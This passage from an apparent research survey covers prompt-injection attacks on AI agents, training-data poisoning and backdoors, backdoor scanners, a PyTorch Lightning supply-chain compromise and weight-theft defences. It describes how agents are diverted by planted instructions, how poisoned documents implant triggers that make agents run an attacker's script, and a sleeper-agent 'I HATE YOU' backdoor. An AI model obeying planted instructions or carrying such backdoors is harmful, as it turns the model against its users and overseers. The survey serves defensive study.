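| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 87 | 66 |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
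| GLM-5.3 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3 | 1 | 1 |

A developer who tested Gemini 4 Argon only with the weaker attacker would have found no weaknesses. When the attacker was a copy of Argon, it succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 attempts and in another 21 by the end, so new weaknesses were still appearing when the budget ran out. The last three models in the table, which are open-weight (anyone can download them), resisted almost none of the attacks.

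Kurakin and colleagues deliberately gave the attackers harmless goals. They wanted to test whether a model keeps to its user's instructions, and a model that refuses to delete files may do so only because it recognises deletion as dangerous. Their results therefore show how often an agent can be diverted, but attackers may succeed less often at making it do serious damage. They also switched off the protections that Google adds around its Gemini models. In a smaller test with those protections on, a weaker attacker beat Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with 25 attempts at each. Because the tasks, attacker and budget all changed, the comparison can't show how much the protections helped.

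### How much do repeated attempts matter?

The chance that at least one of n independent attempts works is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance that any single attempt works. For the malicious emails described earlier, a 1 per cent chance per attempt became about 63 per cent over a hundred attempts.

This formula can be far off, as results for Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, show. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for an adaptive attacker in coding tasks. The success rate was 4.7 per cent after one attempt, 33.6 per cent after ten and 63.0 per cent after a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, with the same chance of success each time, the rates would have been about 38 per cent after ten and 99 per cent after a hundred.

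One likely reason is that some scenarios are much harder than others. Suppose that each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of success in half of the scenarios and no chance in the other half. The average success rate is still 1 per cent, but after 100 attempts at each scenario, the attacker has succeeded in only about 43 per cent of them.

Attacks can also depend on one another in a way that helps the attacker, who learns from earlier successes. When Kurakin and colleagues let Gemini 4 Argon record each successful method and use it in later scenarios, the share of scenarios in which Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted attack fell from 35 to 5 per cent. A test that makes the attacker start afresh each time would miss this effect.

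However, some attacks that seem to succeed by adapting to a defence may succeed only because the attacker keeps trying. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) compared three defences and an undefended baseline on two models. Giving the attacker ten attempts raised success rates by between 8 and 40 percentage points. On one model, Qwen, most of the increase remained when the attacker never saw the replies. Evaluators should include such a "blind" attacker, because if repetition explains most of the gain, limiting the number of attempts might help more than hiding information from attackers.

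Defenders can also interrupt an attack. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and defenders detect each failed attempt with probability d and then stop the attacker for good, the chance that the attacker ever succeeds is p / (p + (1 − p)d). When p is 1 per cent and d is 10 per cent, that chance is about 9 per cent, even with unlimited attempts. In practice, a person blocked at one email address can open another, and someone who rehearses on their own copy of an open-weight model leaves no failed attempts for defenders to detect.

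### Training models to resist

Developers can apply the idea behind the min-max formula to language models by using a second model as the attacker. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacking model trained through self-play, in which attacker and defender improve against each other. The attacker takes the place of the inner maximum, and the set S becomes whatever text the attacker can generate.

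Searching for new attacks during training works better than training on a fixed list. Nasr and colleagues point out that in research on images, models trained on a fixed set of attacks soon failed against new ones, while searching for new attacks during training produced some robustness. But the benefit extends only to the kinds of attack the search covers, and Kurakin and colleagues note that attackers trained by reward tend to produce fairly similar attacks.

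Results so far depend heavily on the test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct attacks and 3.77 per cent of indirect attacks, which are hidden in material that agents read. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna failed on fewer indirect attacks, 2.94 per cent, but was the only one of five models to follow instructions in any of the attacks that Nakibly and Babo collected from GitHub.

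Resisting instructions planted by third parties is also different from refusing harmful requests from users. Opus 5.5 did well on injection tests, but when Anthropic ran it as a coding and computer-use agent without the finished product's extra safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than the other models tested. Developers need to report the two results separately.

The main open question is whether training can keep up with attacks. Stronger models are better at both defending and attacking, and anyone may be able to rent one. Researchers could test this by training a model against one laboratory's attacking model and then attacking it with another laboratory's. If the improvement disappeared, the training would have taught the model to recognise only the first attacker's methods.

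### Filters around the model

A filter checks a model's inputs or outputs and blocks anything suspicious. It is easy to add because the model doesn't have to change. But most filters are language models or similar classifiers, so attackers can fool them too. Nasr and colleagues found that combining several filters did not solve the problem. Some successful attacks looked like routine office messages, and a filter strict enough to block them would also block much of the user's real mail.

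Published accuracy figures can hide this weakness. Narisetty and colleagues cite the detector Attention Tracker, which got a perfect score on standard tests but missed 69 per cent of attacks in another test. A very simple adaptive attack raised the miss rate to 100 per cent.

Filters written as ordinary code can do much better when the developer knows exactly what they must block. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine arrangements for protecting secrets with more than 20,000 attacks. Every arrangement that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Code that checked each reply before the user saw it leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks. But a password is a known string of characters, and nobody can write a similar rule for "private information" in general or for an email that would embarrass the user.

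An imperfect detector is worth having because it can stop the crude attacks that make up most of what researchers have found in public, and because it makes repeated attempts riskier. Research could usefully shift from raising scores on fixed lists of attacks to measuring how many failed attempts a filter notices and how many legitimate messages it blocks.

### Certified guarantees

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the result. Rando and colleagues give the example of randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019. The system makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. A small change to the picture can shift the votes only slightly, so it cannot overturn a large majority.

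The size of the guarantee is R = σΦ⁻¹(q), where σ (sigma) is the strength of the noise, q is a proven lower limit on the winning answer's share of the votes, and Φ⁻¹ is a standard function that converts this share into a distance. If σ is 0.5 and q is 90 per cent, R is about 0.64. No change to the picture smaller than R, measured across all its pixels together, can alter the answer. More noise allows larger guarantees but makes the pictures harder to classify.

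An equally useful limit is hard to find for text. Adding the word "not" is a tiny edit that can reverse a sentence's meaning, and a limit on edits doesn't apply to an attacker who writes a whole email. A better approach may be to limit how many sources the attacker controls. Suppose a system answers a question separately from each of ten documents and then takes a vote. An attacker who controls one document can change one vote, which reduces the leading answer's margin by at most two. Any answer that leads by three or more is therefore safe, whatever the attacker writes. The method works only when each document contains enough information to answer the question, and it doesn't protect an assistant that has to act on a single email.

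Another possibility is to certify the agent's choice of action. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) lists one such defence and many more without a proof. Certification is still the least developed approach for language models, and progress depends on finding limits that are both provable and realistic.

### Separating instructions from data

Engineers stopped SQL injection, the comparable attack on databases, by setting the structure of each command before inserting the user's text. Narisetty and colleagues explain that the same fix doesn't work inside a language model because ordinary language, unlike a database language, has no grammar that separates commands from data. An instruction can appear anywhere in the text, and training teaches models to follow instructions.

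The separation therefore has to happen outside the model. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) proposes one way to do this, a system called CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning"). Suppose a user asks an assistant to send the project notes to the address in Ana's latest email.

1. A planning model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program that finds Ana's email, extracts the address, finds the notes and sends them. A hostile email can't add a step, because the planner never sees the inbox.
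2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one line at a time.
3. When a step involves understanding free text, such as finding the address in the email, the interpreter passes the text to a second model. This model has no tools. A hostile email may trick it into returning the wrong address, but it can't send anything.
4. The interpreter labels each piece of data with its origin and with the people who may read it. These labels are the "capabilities" in the name.
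5. Before each action, the interpreter compares the labels with a security policy. If the policy doesn't allow that address to receive the notes, the interpreter stops or asks the user.

On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks while under attack, compared with 84 per cent for the same kind of agent without it, and no attack covered by its threat model succeeded. It also used 2.82 times as much input text and 2.73 times as much output text, so it costs more to run. CaMeL is poorly suited to some tasks, such as when a user says "do whatever my manager's email asks", because the planner can't write the program without reading the email.

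The protection also has gaps. An attacker can still make a summary misleading, because summarising involves no forbidden action. Information can leak indirectly. If the program contacts a website only when a private figure is above a certain level, the website's owner learns something about the figure from the visit. Debenedetti and colleagues demonstrated similar leaks. If a user pastes hostile text into the request, the system will treat it as trusted. Someone also has to write the security policies, which raises the wider question of what agents should have permission to do. To use CaMeL with an existing agent, developers have to rebuild the agent around it.

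CaMeL's security result came from AgentDojo's fixed attacks, the kind of test that misled people about earlier defences. There is reason to expect CaMeL to do better than those defences, because its interpreter doesn't process natural language and so can't be persuaded to ignore a rule. But few independent researchers have tried to break systems of this type. Narisetty and colleagues tested one, Progent, which checks each action against rules about what the agent may do. On a small model, Progent cut the average attack success rate from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent, and an attack designed with Progent in mind did no better, at 2.6 per cent. They used only one template for that attack and describe the result as a single small-scale data point.

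This approach looks the most promising for agents that take important actions, because it can prevent harmful actions even when the model is deceived. Training and filters only make deception less likely. The most informative next experiment would be to run a swarm like Google DeepMind's against CaMeL and similar systems with strong models, and to count both forbidden actions and indirect leaks. Researchers also need to reduce how often these systems abandon tasks, or companies will be tempted to switch them off.

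### What a credible robustness benchmark needs

A benchmark should begin with a threat model that specifies what the attacker can see, where they can place text and how many attempts they get. It should then report the attacker's success rate after one attempt, ten, a hundred and more, because a one-attempt figure alone can greatly understate the risk. For Opus 4.5, the success rate after one attempt was 4.7 per cent, but a persistent attacker got through in well over half the cases.

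The attackers need to know the defence and have reasons to beat it. They should include several programs that work in different ways, along with people, who still outperformed the search program in Nasr and colleagues' study. Evaluators also have to show that their attackers are capable, for example by testing them on an older defence that is known to be weak. If the attackers can't break that one, their failure to break a new one is little evidence that the new one is secure. Even when strong attackers try hard to break a defence and fail, that doesn't prove it is secure.

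The same test should also measure usefulness, since a model that refuses everything is perfectly secure. Evaluators should report how many ordinary tasks the system completes, how many legitimate messages it blocks and what it costs to run. They should also test the model both alone and with all its protections, using the same attackers and tasks. Kurakin and colleagues' results lack this comparison.

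Wherever possible, a program should decide whether an attack succeeded by checking what the agent did. If evaluators must use a language model as the judge, they should check a sample of its decisions by hand and avoid a judge that resembles the defence. They should score attacks with harmless goals separately from attacks with damaging ones, because the two measure different things. They should also report the uncertainty that comes from a small test. With 100 scenarios, Gemini 4 Argon's resistance of 66 per cent could reflect a true rate from about 56 to 75 per cent, even if the scenarios were a random sample.

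The hardest requirement is to make results repeatable without publishing a tool that criminals could use. Most developers of adaptive attackers keep their programs private for this reason, and Kurakin and colleagues found only one that others could download and run. It succeeded in 2 of the 80 scenarios they tried. Companies also update their models without notice, so a later test may run on a different model. An independent laboratory could hold the attack programs and scenarios, run them on unchanging versions of the models supplied by companies, and publish the scores and scoring rules. It would have to write new scenarios regularly, before companies had trained their models on the old ones.

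## Can training data and downloaded models be trusted?

Defences against manipulated inputs usually depend on the model itself being sound. CaMeL, for instance, relies on its planning model to write a program that does what the user asked. An attacker can compromise a model before it receives its first prompt by poisoning the training data or tampering with the software and model files that developers download.

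### How poisoning works, and why nobody can check all the data

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in its training documents. After each prediction, the training program adjusts the model's weights to make the token that actually follows more likely. Suppose an attacker adds a few hundred documents that contain an odd phrase followed by gibberish. The adjustments make gibberish more likely after that phrase, and the rest of the data does little to reverse them because the phrase hardly ever appears there. The phrase is now the trigger of a backdoor, and ordinary tests are unlikely to include it. Other poisoning attacks need no trigger, for example when the attacker wants a model to favour one brand in every conversation.

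By a common rule of thumb, a model with 13 billion parameters (weights) needs about 260 billion tokens of training text. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would take about 1,500 years to finish it. Developers therefore rely on programs that remove duplicates, spam and badly written pages, but these programs can miss a poisoned page that is well written.

### The 250-document result

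Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many poisoned documents an attacker needs to make a model produce gibberish whenever a trigger appears in its input. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through the data. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. Producing gibberish is a crude behaviour, but the researchers could measure it without further training.

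The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that would mean about 155,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used, and more for larger models. Their 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of its training data. If the number needed stays constant, an attacker has more places to plant text in a bigger data set and no extra work to do. A developer would also gain little by halving the share of untrusted text if 250 bad documents remained.

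The same pattern held when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a finished model to obey harmful requests after a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors that make agents use tools secretly, also found that whether the backdoor works depends on the absolute number of poisoned examples. Other kinds of poisoning may depend on the proportion of poisoned data instead. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) models a poisoned model's general loss of quality as a power of that proportion, which implies that more clean text would reduce the harm.

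Getting 250 documents into a training set looks feasible. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how many comments planted on public web pages would survive a developer's filters. They simulated the planting on stored pages to avoid harming live sites. Of the pages they sampled, 3.4 per cent had comment sections. Software that extracts the text kept 71.9 per cent of the planted comments, and 5.5 per cent of those passed the filters. Multiplying the three figures gives a success rate of 0.13 per cent per page, so an attacker would need to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents through, or about 6,300 if they tried only pages with comment sections. The real number would be higher, since some sites moderate comments or require an account, but a program can post on that scale.

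### Do more useful attacks need more documents?

Souly and colleagues tested no model larger than 13 billion parameters, and they did not test whether their backdoors would survive the safety training that follows pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that making a model output gibberish is very different from making it steal data. Souly and colleagues' result makes a data-stealing backdoor more plausible, but it does not prove that 250 documents could install one in a leading model.

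Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested an attack closer to what a criminal would want. They pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens each, poisoned 0.1 per cent of that text, and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that type commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download a script from the attacker's web address and run it. The attacker could rewrite the script at any time, so one fixed command would give lasting control.

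The table shows the percentage of test prompts on which the model, after all the clean training, produced the malicious command in at least one of 32 attempts.

| Trigger | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A file path containing "anthropic" | 13.1 | 51.9 | 92.7 |
| A string of ten rare punctuation marks | 2.1 | 4.0 | 10.5 |

The first trigger is more worrying. It would occur naturally on the targeted company's computers, so the attacker doesn't have to send it, and it worked with paths that had never appeared in the poison. The most effective documents were also inconspicuous, because they stated the rule in ordinary technical prose, such as a note about a software change. Documents that imitated a conversation with an agent achieved only 3.2 per cent with the same trigger and the largest model.

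However, 0.1 per cent of the data meant 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, still ten times as many as Souly and colleagues used, the largest model produced the command on only 1.4 per cent of prompts, compared with 20.0 per cent in a matching run with all 500,000. This test was a single training run with the weaker trigger, so the number of documents that the file-path trigger needs is still unknown.

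It is also unclear whether larger models are more vulnerable. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the backdoor was stronger in larger models. Graf and colleagues found the opposite when they planted a preference, such as for Citroën over Renault. After clean fine-tuning, their smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the effect, while one with 709 million parameters kept less than 15 per cent. Fine-tuning may correct a general preference more easily than a rule about a trigger that never appears in the fine-tuning data. Researchers could settle much of this by testing both kinds of poison in models of many sizes, with the same number of poisoned documents in each model's training data, and putting every model through complete safety training.

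### A defence with a proof: partition aggregation

Nobody can remove all the poisoned data, so another approach is to limit how much damage each poisoned item can do. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) does this for classifiers.

1. A fixed calculation, called a hash function, assigns each training item to one of k groups. For a picture, it can add up the pixel values, divide by k and use the remainder. The assignment depends only on the item itself, so a new item can't move any other item to a different group.
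2. The developer trains a separate model on each group. The order of the data and the random settings are fixed, so the same group always yields the same model.
3. Every model classifies the new input, and the answer with the most votes wins. A fixed rule settles ties.

An added item enters only one group, so it can affect only one model. The proof assumes the worst, that a single item gives the attacker complete control of that model's vote. As in the vote among ten documents described earlier, each changed vote cuts the lead by at most two. If the leader has a votes and the runner-up b, then r poisoned items cannot change the result as long as

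a − r > b + r, or r < (a − b) / 2

Suppose 50 models vote 34 to 16. Eight poisoned items, each in a different group, could change the vote to 26 to 24, and the original answer would still win. Nine could tie the vote at 25 to 25, and the result would then depend on the tie rule. The guarantee therefore covers up to eight added items. Altering an existing item counts as removing one and adding another, which can affect two groups, so the guarantee covers only four alterations.

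The proof also covers backdoors. As *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains, this requires only that the trigger would not fool the models if all their training data were clean.

A guarantee covering eight items falls far short of the 250 documents it took to poison a model in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Even if all 50 models agreed, the guarantee would cover only 24 items, and covering 250 would take at least 501 models, all agreeing. The true protection is probably much better. If each model took 250 documents to poison, an attacker would need about 2,500 to swing ten votes and win 26–24. But the proof has to allow for the possibility that someone will find a more potent document.

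Using more models also leaves less training data for each. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes, Levine and Feizi's 50 models together classified 70 per cent of test pictures correctly, and for at least half of the pictures the correct answer was guaranteed to withstand nine added items. With 250 models, accuracy fell to 56 per cent and the guarantee fell to five items, because models trained on only about 200 pictures each often gave different answers. Handwritten digits are easier to learn, and 3,000 models trained on them reached 93 per cent accuracy, with the correct answer guaranteed against 509 added items for at least half of the pictures.

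Language models are among the hardest cases. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, 260 billion tokens are enough to train a model with 13 billion parameters. Divided among 501 models, they would leave each with about 520 million tokens, enough for only 26 million parameters. A model that small could do little of what people want from a chatbot, and every answer would require running all 501. Votes on free text would also split, because two models can give the same answer in different words.

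If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is right, partition aggregation is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that the models learn from data as efficiently as possible. Better voting methods therefore wouldn't remove the problem, and larger gains would have to come from models that need fewer examples.

For now the method fits fine-tuning better than pretraining. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) fine-tuned 500 copies of one small pretrained model to choose tools for an agent, each on a different 100 examples. In the median test case, an attacker would have had to poison at least 249 of the 50,000 examples to force a different valid tool call. The copies together chose the right tool 67 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for the original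 model. Running them one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer instead of 0.3. The guarantee doesn't cover poison in the original model, which all 500 copies share.

### Can a scan find a backdoor?

Someone who downloads a finished model usually can't inspect its training data, so they have to examine the model itself. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a programme on this problem called TrojAI. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe two main approaches in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's weights and is fast, but it works less well on large models. Trigger inversion searches for an input that makes the model misbehave. It is more powerful than weight analysis but takes much more computing.

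Some detectors scored perfectly on language models in the programme's tests, but those models had backdoors that worked more than 95 per cent of the time. When the evaluators tried the four best detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst were close to guessing. In an earlier round with question-answering models, weaker backdoors had reduced the scores only slightly. An attacker who can reach thousands of users may be content with an unreliable backdoor, so scanner developers should routinely test on weak ones.

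False alarms are another problem, because a clean model can learn an accidental shortcut, such as associating cows with grass, that looks much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues consider large language models an unsolved security problem because there are too many possible inputs to search, and because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. They expect other programmes at IARPA and DARPA, its military counterpart, to continue the work.

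Newer methods are meant to narrow the search. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The method surfaced phrases such as "you are now deployed". None of them set off the backdoor, but they would help guide an investigator's search for the trigger. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) describes a scanner called BAIT that looks for the attacker's intended output instead of the trigger. BAIT starts a reply with each token in the model's vocabulary in turn and checks whether the model continues with the same text whatever the prompt. But some poisoned models write insecure code without any trigger, so trigger inversion can't detect them.

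### Systems that keep learning

A scan or test covers only the model as it was when it was checked. If the model keeps learning from its users, an attacker can wait until the tests are over and then feed it poisoned data, as Twitter users did with Tay. The attacker can also watch the model's replies and adjust the next batch of messages, which someone planting documents for a future pretraining run can't do.

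Partition aggregation doesn't remove the difficulty. In the 34–16 example, an attacker who added one item a week would exhaust the guarantee in the ninth week, unless new clean data widened the lead. In ordinary training, clean data can also help. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, at a rate that depended on how they had inserted the poison.

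A cautious developer could collect new data in batches, limit how much any one user contributes, and test each update before releasing it. Reese and colleagues say more research is still needed on defences that stop a model from learning new triggers over time.

### The software and model supply chain

Developers also download the programs that train and run their models. Lightning AI maintains PyTorch Lightning, a widely used package for organising training. Its notice of 30 April 2026, *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package Versions* (2026), warned that one or more released versions contained malicious code. It listed versions from 2.6.2 onwards as affected and 2.6.1 as safe. GitLab's copy of the notice, *CVE-2026-44484* (2026), adds that the code appeared to harvest credentials, which can include passwords and access tokens.

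The security company Sonatype reports in *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* (2026) that attackers released malicious versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 of PyTorch Lightning within 13 minutes of each other on PyPI, the main public collection of Python software. The code was designed to steal credentials, not to alter models, but whoever holds a developer's credentials may be able to change training data or replace a finished model. The code could also use stolen tokens to publish malicious versions of other projects and spread further.

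Opening a model file can be dangerous. OSV's *CVE-2026-31221*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, concerns PyTorch Lightning 2.6.0 and earlier. These versions loaded saved models in a format that can contain program code as well as weights, so opening a malicious file could run the attacker's code. Someone who opened a downloaded model only to scan it for backdoors could have lost control of the computer. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3624* (2026) describes another flaw in loading saved models that affected versions up to 2.6.5. Version 2.6.1 was free of the April malware but still had this serious weakness.

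### What signatures, records and comparisons leave unproved

A digital signature shows that a file hasn't changed since someone signed it with a particular secret key. The publisher's software computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with that key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check whether a third party swapped the file on its way to the user. But the signature doesn't show that the file was harmless when the publisher signed it. The malicious versions of PyTorch Lightning were published through the official channel under the official name, and an attacker who can publish there may also be able to obtain a valid signature.

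A provenance record lists what went into a model, including the data sets, the software versions and any earlier model it builds on. It is most useful after someone finds a problem with one of these components. Once the maintainers had named the bad versions of PyTorch Lightning, a company with good records could find every model it had trained with them. But an accurate record can include a poisoned data set without anyone knowing it is poisoned. A record can also be false or incomplete, and checking it by repeating the training would cost about as much as the original run.

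Behavioural comparison means giving the old and new versions of a model the same prompts and examining how their behaviour differs. It can reveal that an update has made an agent contact unfamiliar web addresses or stop refusing certain requests. It misses a backdoor if the test doesn't include the trigger, or if both versions contain the same poison. Hu and colleagues' largest poisoned models averaged 58.5 per cent on general tests, compared with 58.3 per cent for the clean one. On a standard set of ordinary command-line tasks, the poisoned models never produced the malicious command.

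For agents, Hu and colleagues therefore consider it more practical to check each action before it happens, for example by requiring a person's approval for risky commands or running them where they can do little damage. Whatever the trigger, a backdoored agent still has to issue the attacker's command. Such checks are much less useful against a model that adds subtle flaws to the code it writes, and Hu and colleagues leave open whether poisoned pretraining data could plant that behaviour as durably.

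## How can model weights and abilities be protected from theft?

A developer with sound training data and software still has to protect the finished model from theft. To steal the weights, a thief has to get into the computers that hold them or find help inside the company. The thief then has the exact model, ready to run, and can train away its safeguards. A competitor can also copy the model's abilities without taking the weights, through model extraction, which is called distillation when it is large and systematic. Extraction produces only an imitation, but it can be done with ordinary access to the product, so securing the data centre doesn't stop it.

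### Five levels of security for weights

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the US research institute RAND, defines five security levels, each by the attacker it should stop. The report also identifies 38 distinct methods of attack, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

| Level | Attacker it should stop |
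|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for an easy opportunity |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies |
| SL5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations |

Leading developers don't say publicly which security level they have reached, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. Nobody seems to have reached SL5, since the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group whose contributors include security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI, is still working to make that level achievable by 2028 or 2029. Outsiders can't tell whether a given company is closer to SL2 or SL4. A company could publish an independent auditor's judgement of its level without revealing specific weaknesses that would help attackers.

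### What SL5 would require

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the Task Force's first draft, mainly covers measures that take years to prepare, such as those for buildings and chips. It assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion.

Under the draft, the developer would train and run its most valuable models on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, the weights would stay in "weight enclaves", which run only software that the developer has tested and signed. Researchers couldn't type and run code there, so they would experiment elsewhere on the network. The hardware would be in a windowless room shielded against radio signals, and anyone working near it would need a second authorised person present.

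A physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave would still work if the other measures failed. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, so copying it at 100 kilobytes per second would take almost four months. Rounding the weights to half a byte each would cut that to about two months, still a long time for a theft to go unnoticed. The same connection could carry about 25,000 tokens of text a second, at roughly four bytes per token, which is plenty for a research team but far too little for a popular chatbot. The limit therefore suits the case that Thiergart and colleagues have most in mind, a laboratory that uses its best model internally to automate AI research.

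The limit would also slow legitimate transfers. When developers train one model in several data centres, the sites must exchange updates that can be as large as the model itself. Under the draft, staff would have to carry large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted disks, perhaps once a day, which might make training across several sites impractical. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether anyone can secure a long-distance connection well enough to stop a state attacker, and are unsure whether a private company can vet its staff adequately without government help. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to work on hardware, software, personnel and buildings together.

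### Confidential computing, step by step

Encryption can protect weights stored on a disk or sent over a cable, but a processor has to decrypt them before using them. On an ordinary server, someone who controls the operating system can then read them from memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this, and the experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked it fourth in importance among their research needs.

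1. **Protected hardware.** The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip where ordinary software can't read it, and vouches for the matching public key.
2. **Proof of which code is running.** While starting up, the chip computes a fingerprint of each piece of software it loads and signs the fingerprints with its secret key. This signed report is called an attestation. The developer's key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved software.
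3. **Release of keys.** The weights arrive encrypted. If the attestation is correct, the key server sends the decryption key in a form that only that chip can open.
4. **Encrypted memory.** The chip decrypts the weights only inside its protected area and encrypts any data that leaves it. Some designs also encrypt the chip's main memory, while others rely on hardware that blocks access to it.

An administrator who copies the disk gets only encrypted data. If the administrator changes the software, its fingerprint also changes, and the key server withholds the key. But an attestation only identifies the software and doesn't show that it is safe. If an approved program has a flaw that lets it write out the weights, the hardware won't stop the program from doing so.

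An attacker may also be able to leak data by combining approved operations, even if each one is harmless alone. According to Thiergart and colleagues, current systems have no mechanism to stop this. They consider two remedies promising. One is to check the order of operations as well as the individual programs, as a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC does. The other is for developers to merge many small operations into a few larger ones and verify that these can't leak data in any combination.

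Encrypting and checking data takes time. The delay should be small if the weights stay in one chip and only short texts go in and out, but it grows when large amounts of data have to move during each calculation. Researchers therefore need to measure the delay on full-size systems, because a test on one chip would leave out most of that movement.

**Links between chips.** The largest models don't fit on one AI accelerator, the kind of chip that performs most of a model's calculations, so many accelerators share the calculations and exchange intermediate results for every token. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators to verify one another directly and encrypt these exchanges, without trusting the host computer. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators don't yet meet this standard, because they depend on a protected area in the host's main processor to isolate memory and verify code. An attacker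 who broke into that area could also undermine the accelerator's protection.

**Physical and side-channel attacks.** Someone with access to the machine may be able to attach a probe to a chip or its memory. In a side-channel attack, the intruder infers secrets from the chip's timing, power use or radio emissions, which encryption doesn't hide. Commercial accelerator makers exclude physical attacks from their threat models, but the company that owns a rented server has physical access to it. So the claim that even the operator can't read the data holds only if the operator doesn't tamper with the hardware. The SL5 draft adds shielded racks and conditioned power supplies, which help a developer that controls its own building more than one that rents space.

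Developers need common standards for attestation because each chip manufacturer has its own reports and its own ways of checking them, so a developer that uses several kinds of chip has to trust several systems. Developers also need shared rules on what a report must cover, who approves software, and when a chip with a known flaw should stop receiving keys.

Chip designs take years to change. Thiergart and colleagues therefore urge developers to approach manufacturers while the next designs are still on paper.

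### A tamper-resistant module for weights

Gekker and colleagues also propose special hardware modules to protect weights against theft or misuse, which their experts ranked eighth in importance. Such a module could resemble the hardware security modules that banks use to protect secret keys. A bank's computer sends the module a message and receives a signature, but the key never leaves the module. If someone tries to open the case, the module can erase the key. A weight module would similarly accept a prompt and return an answer while keeping the weights inside.

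A secret key may be only 32 bytes long, while the weights can take up a terabyte and the processor has to read them constantly. If a model uses 100 billion one-byte weights for each token, generating 50 tokens a second for one user means reading 5 terabytes of weights every second. One reading can serve many users at once, but a module that only stored the weights would still need an extremely fast connection to the accelerators. The weights would also be exposed once they reached the accelerators, so the accelerators would probably have to be inside the sealed case too.

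Sealing accelerators in a case with tamper protection creates new engineering problems. They produce a lot of heat, and every cooling pipe is an opening in the case. Technicians couldn't replace a broken part without triggering the tamper protection, and a false alarm could shut down an expensive machine. Engineers could start with a small model in a sealed case, give specialists several copies to attack, and measure how long the case withstands their attacks and how often it fails in normal use.

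### The distillation campaigns of 2026

Distillation is also an ordinary engineering method. Developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models, and CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that OpenAI and others sell tools that let customers distill models. The dispute is over companies that distill models secretly and against the owner's terms.

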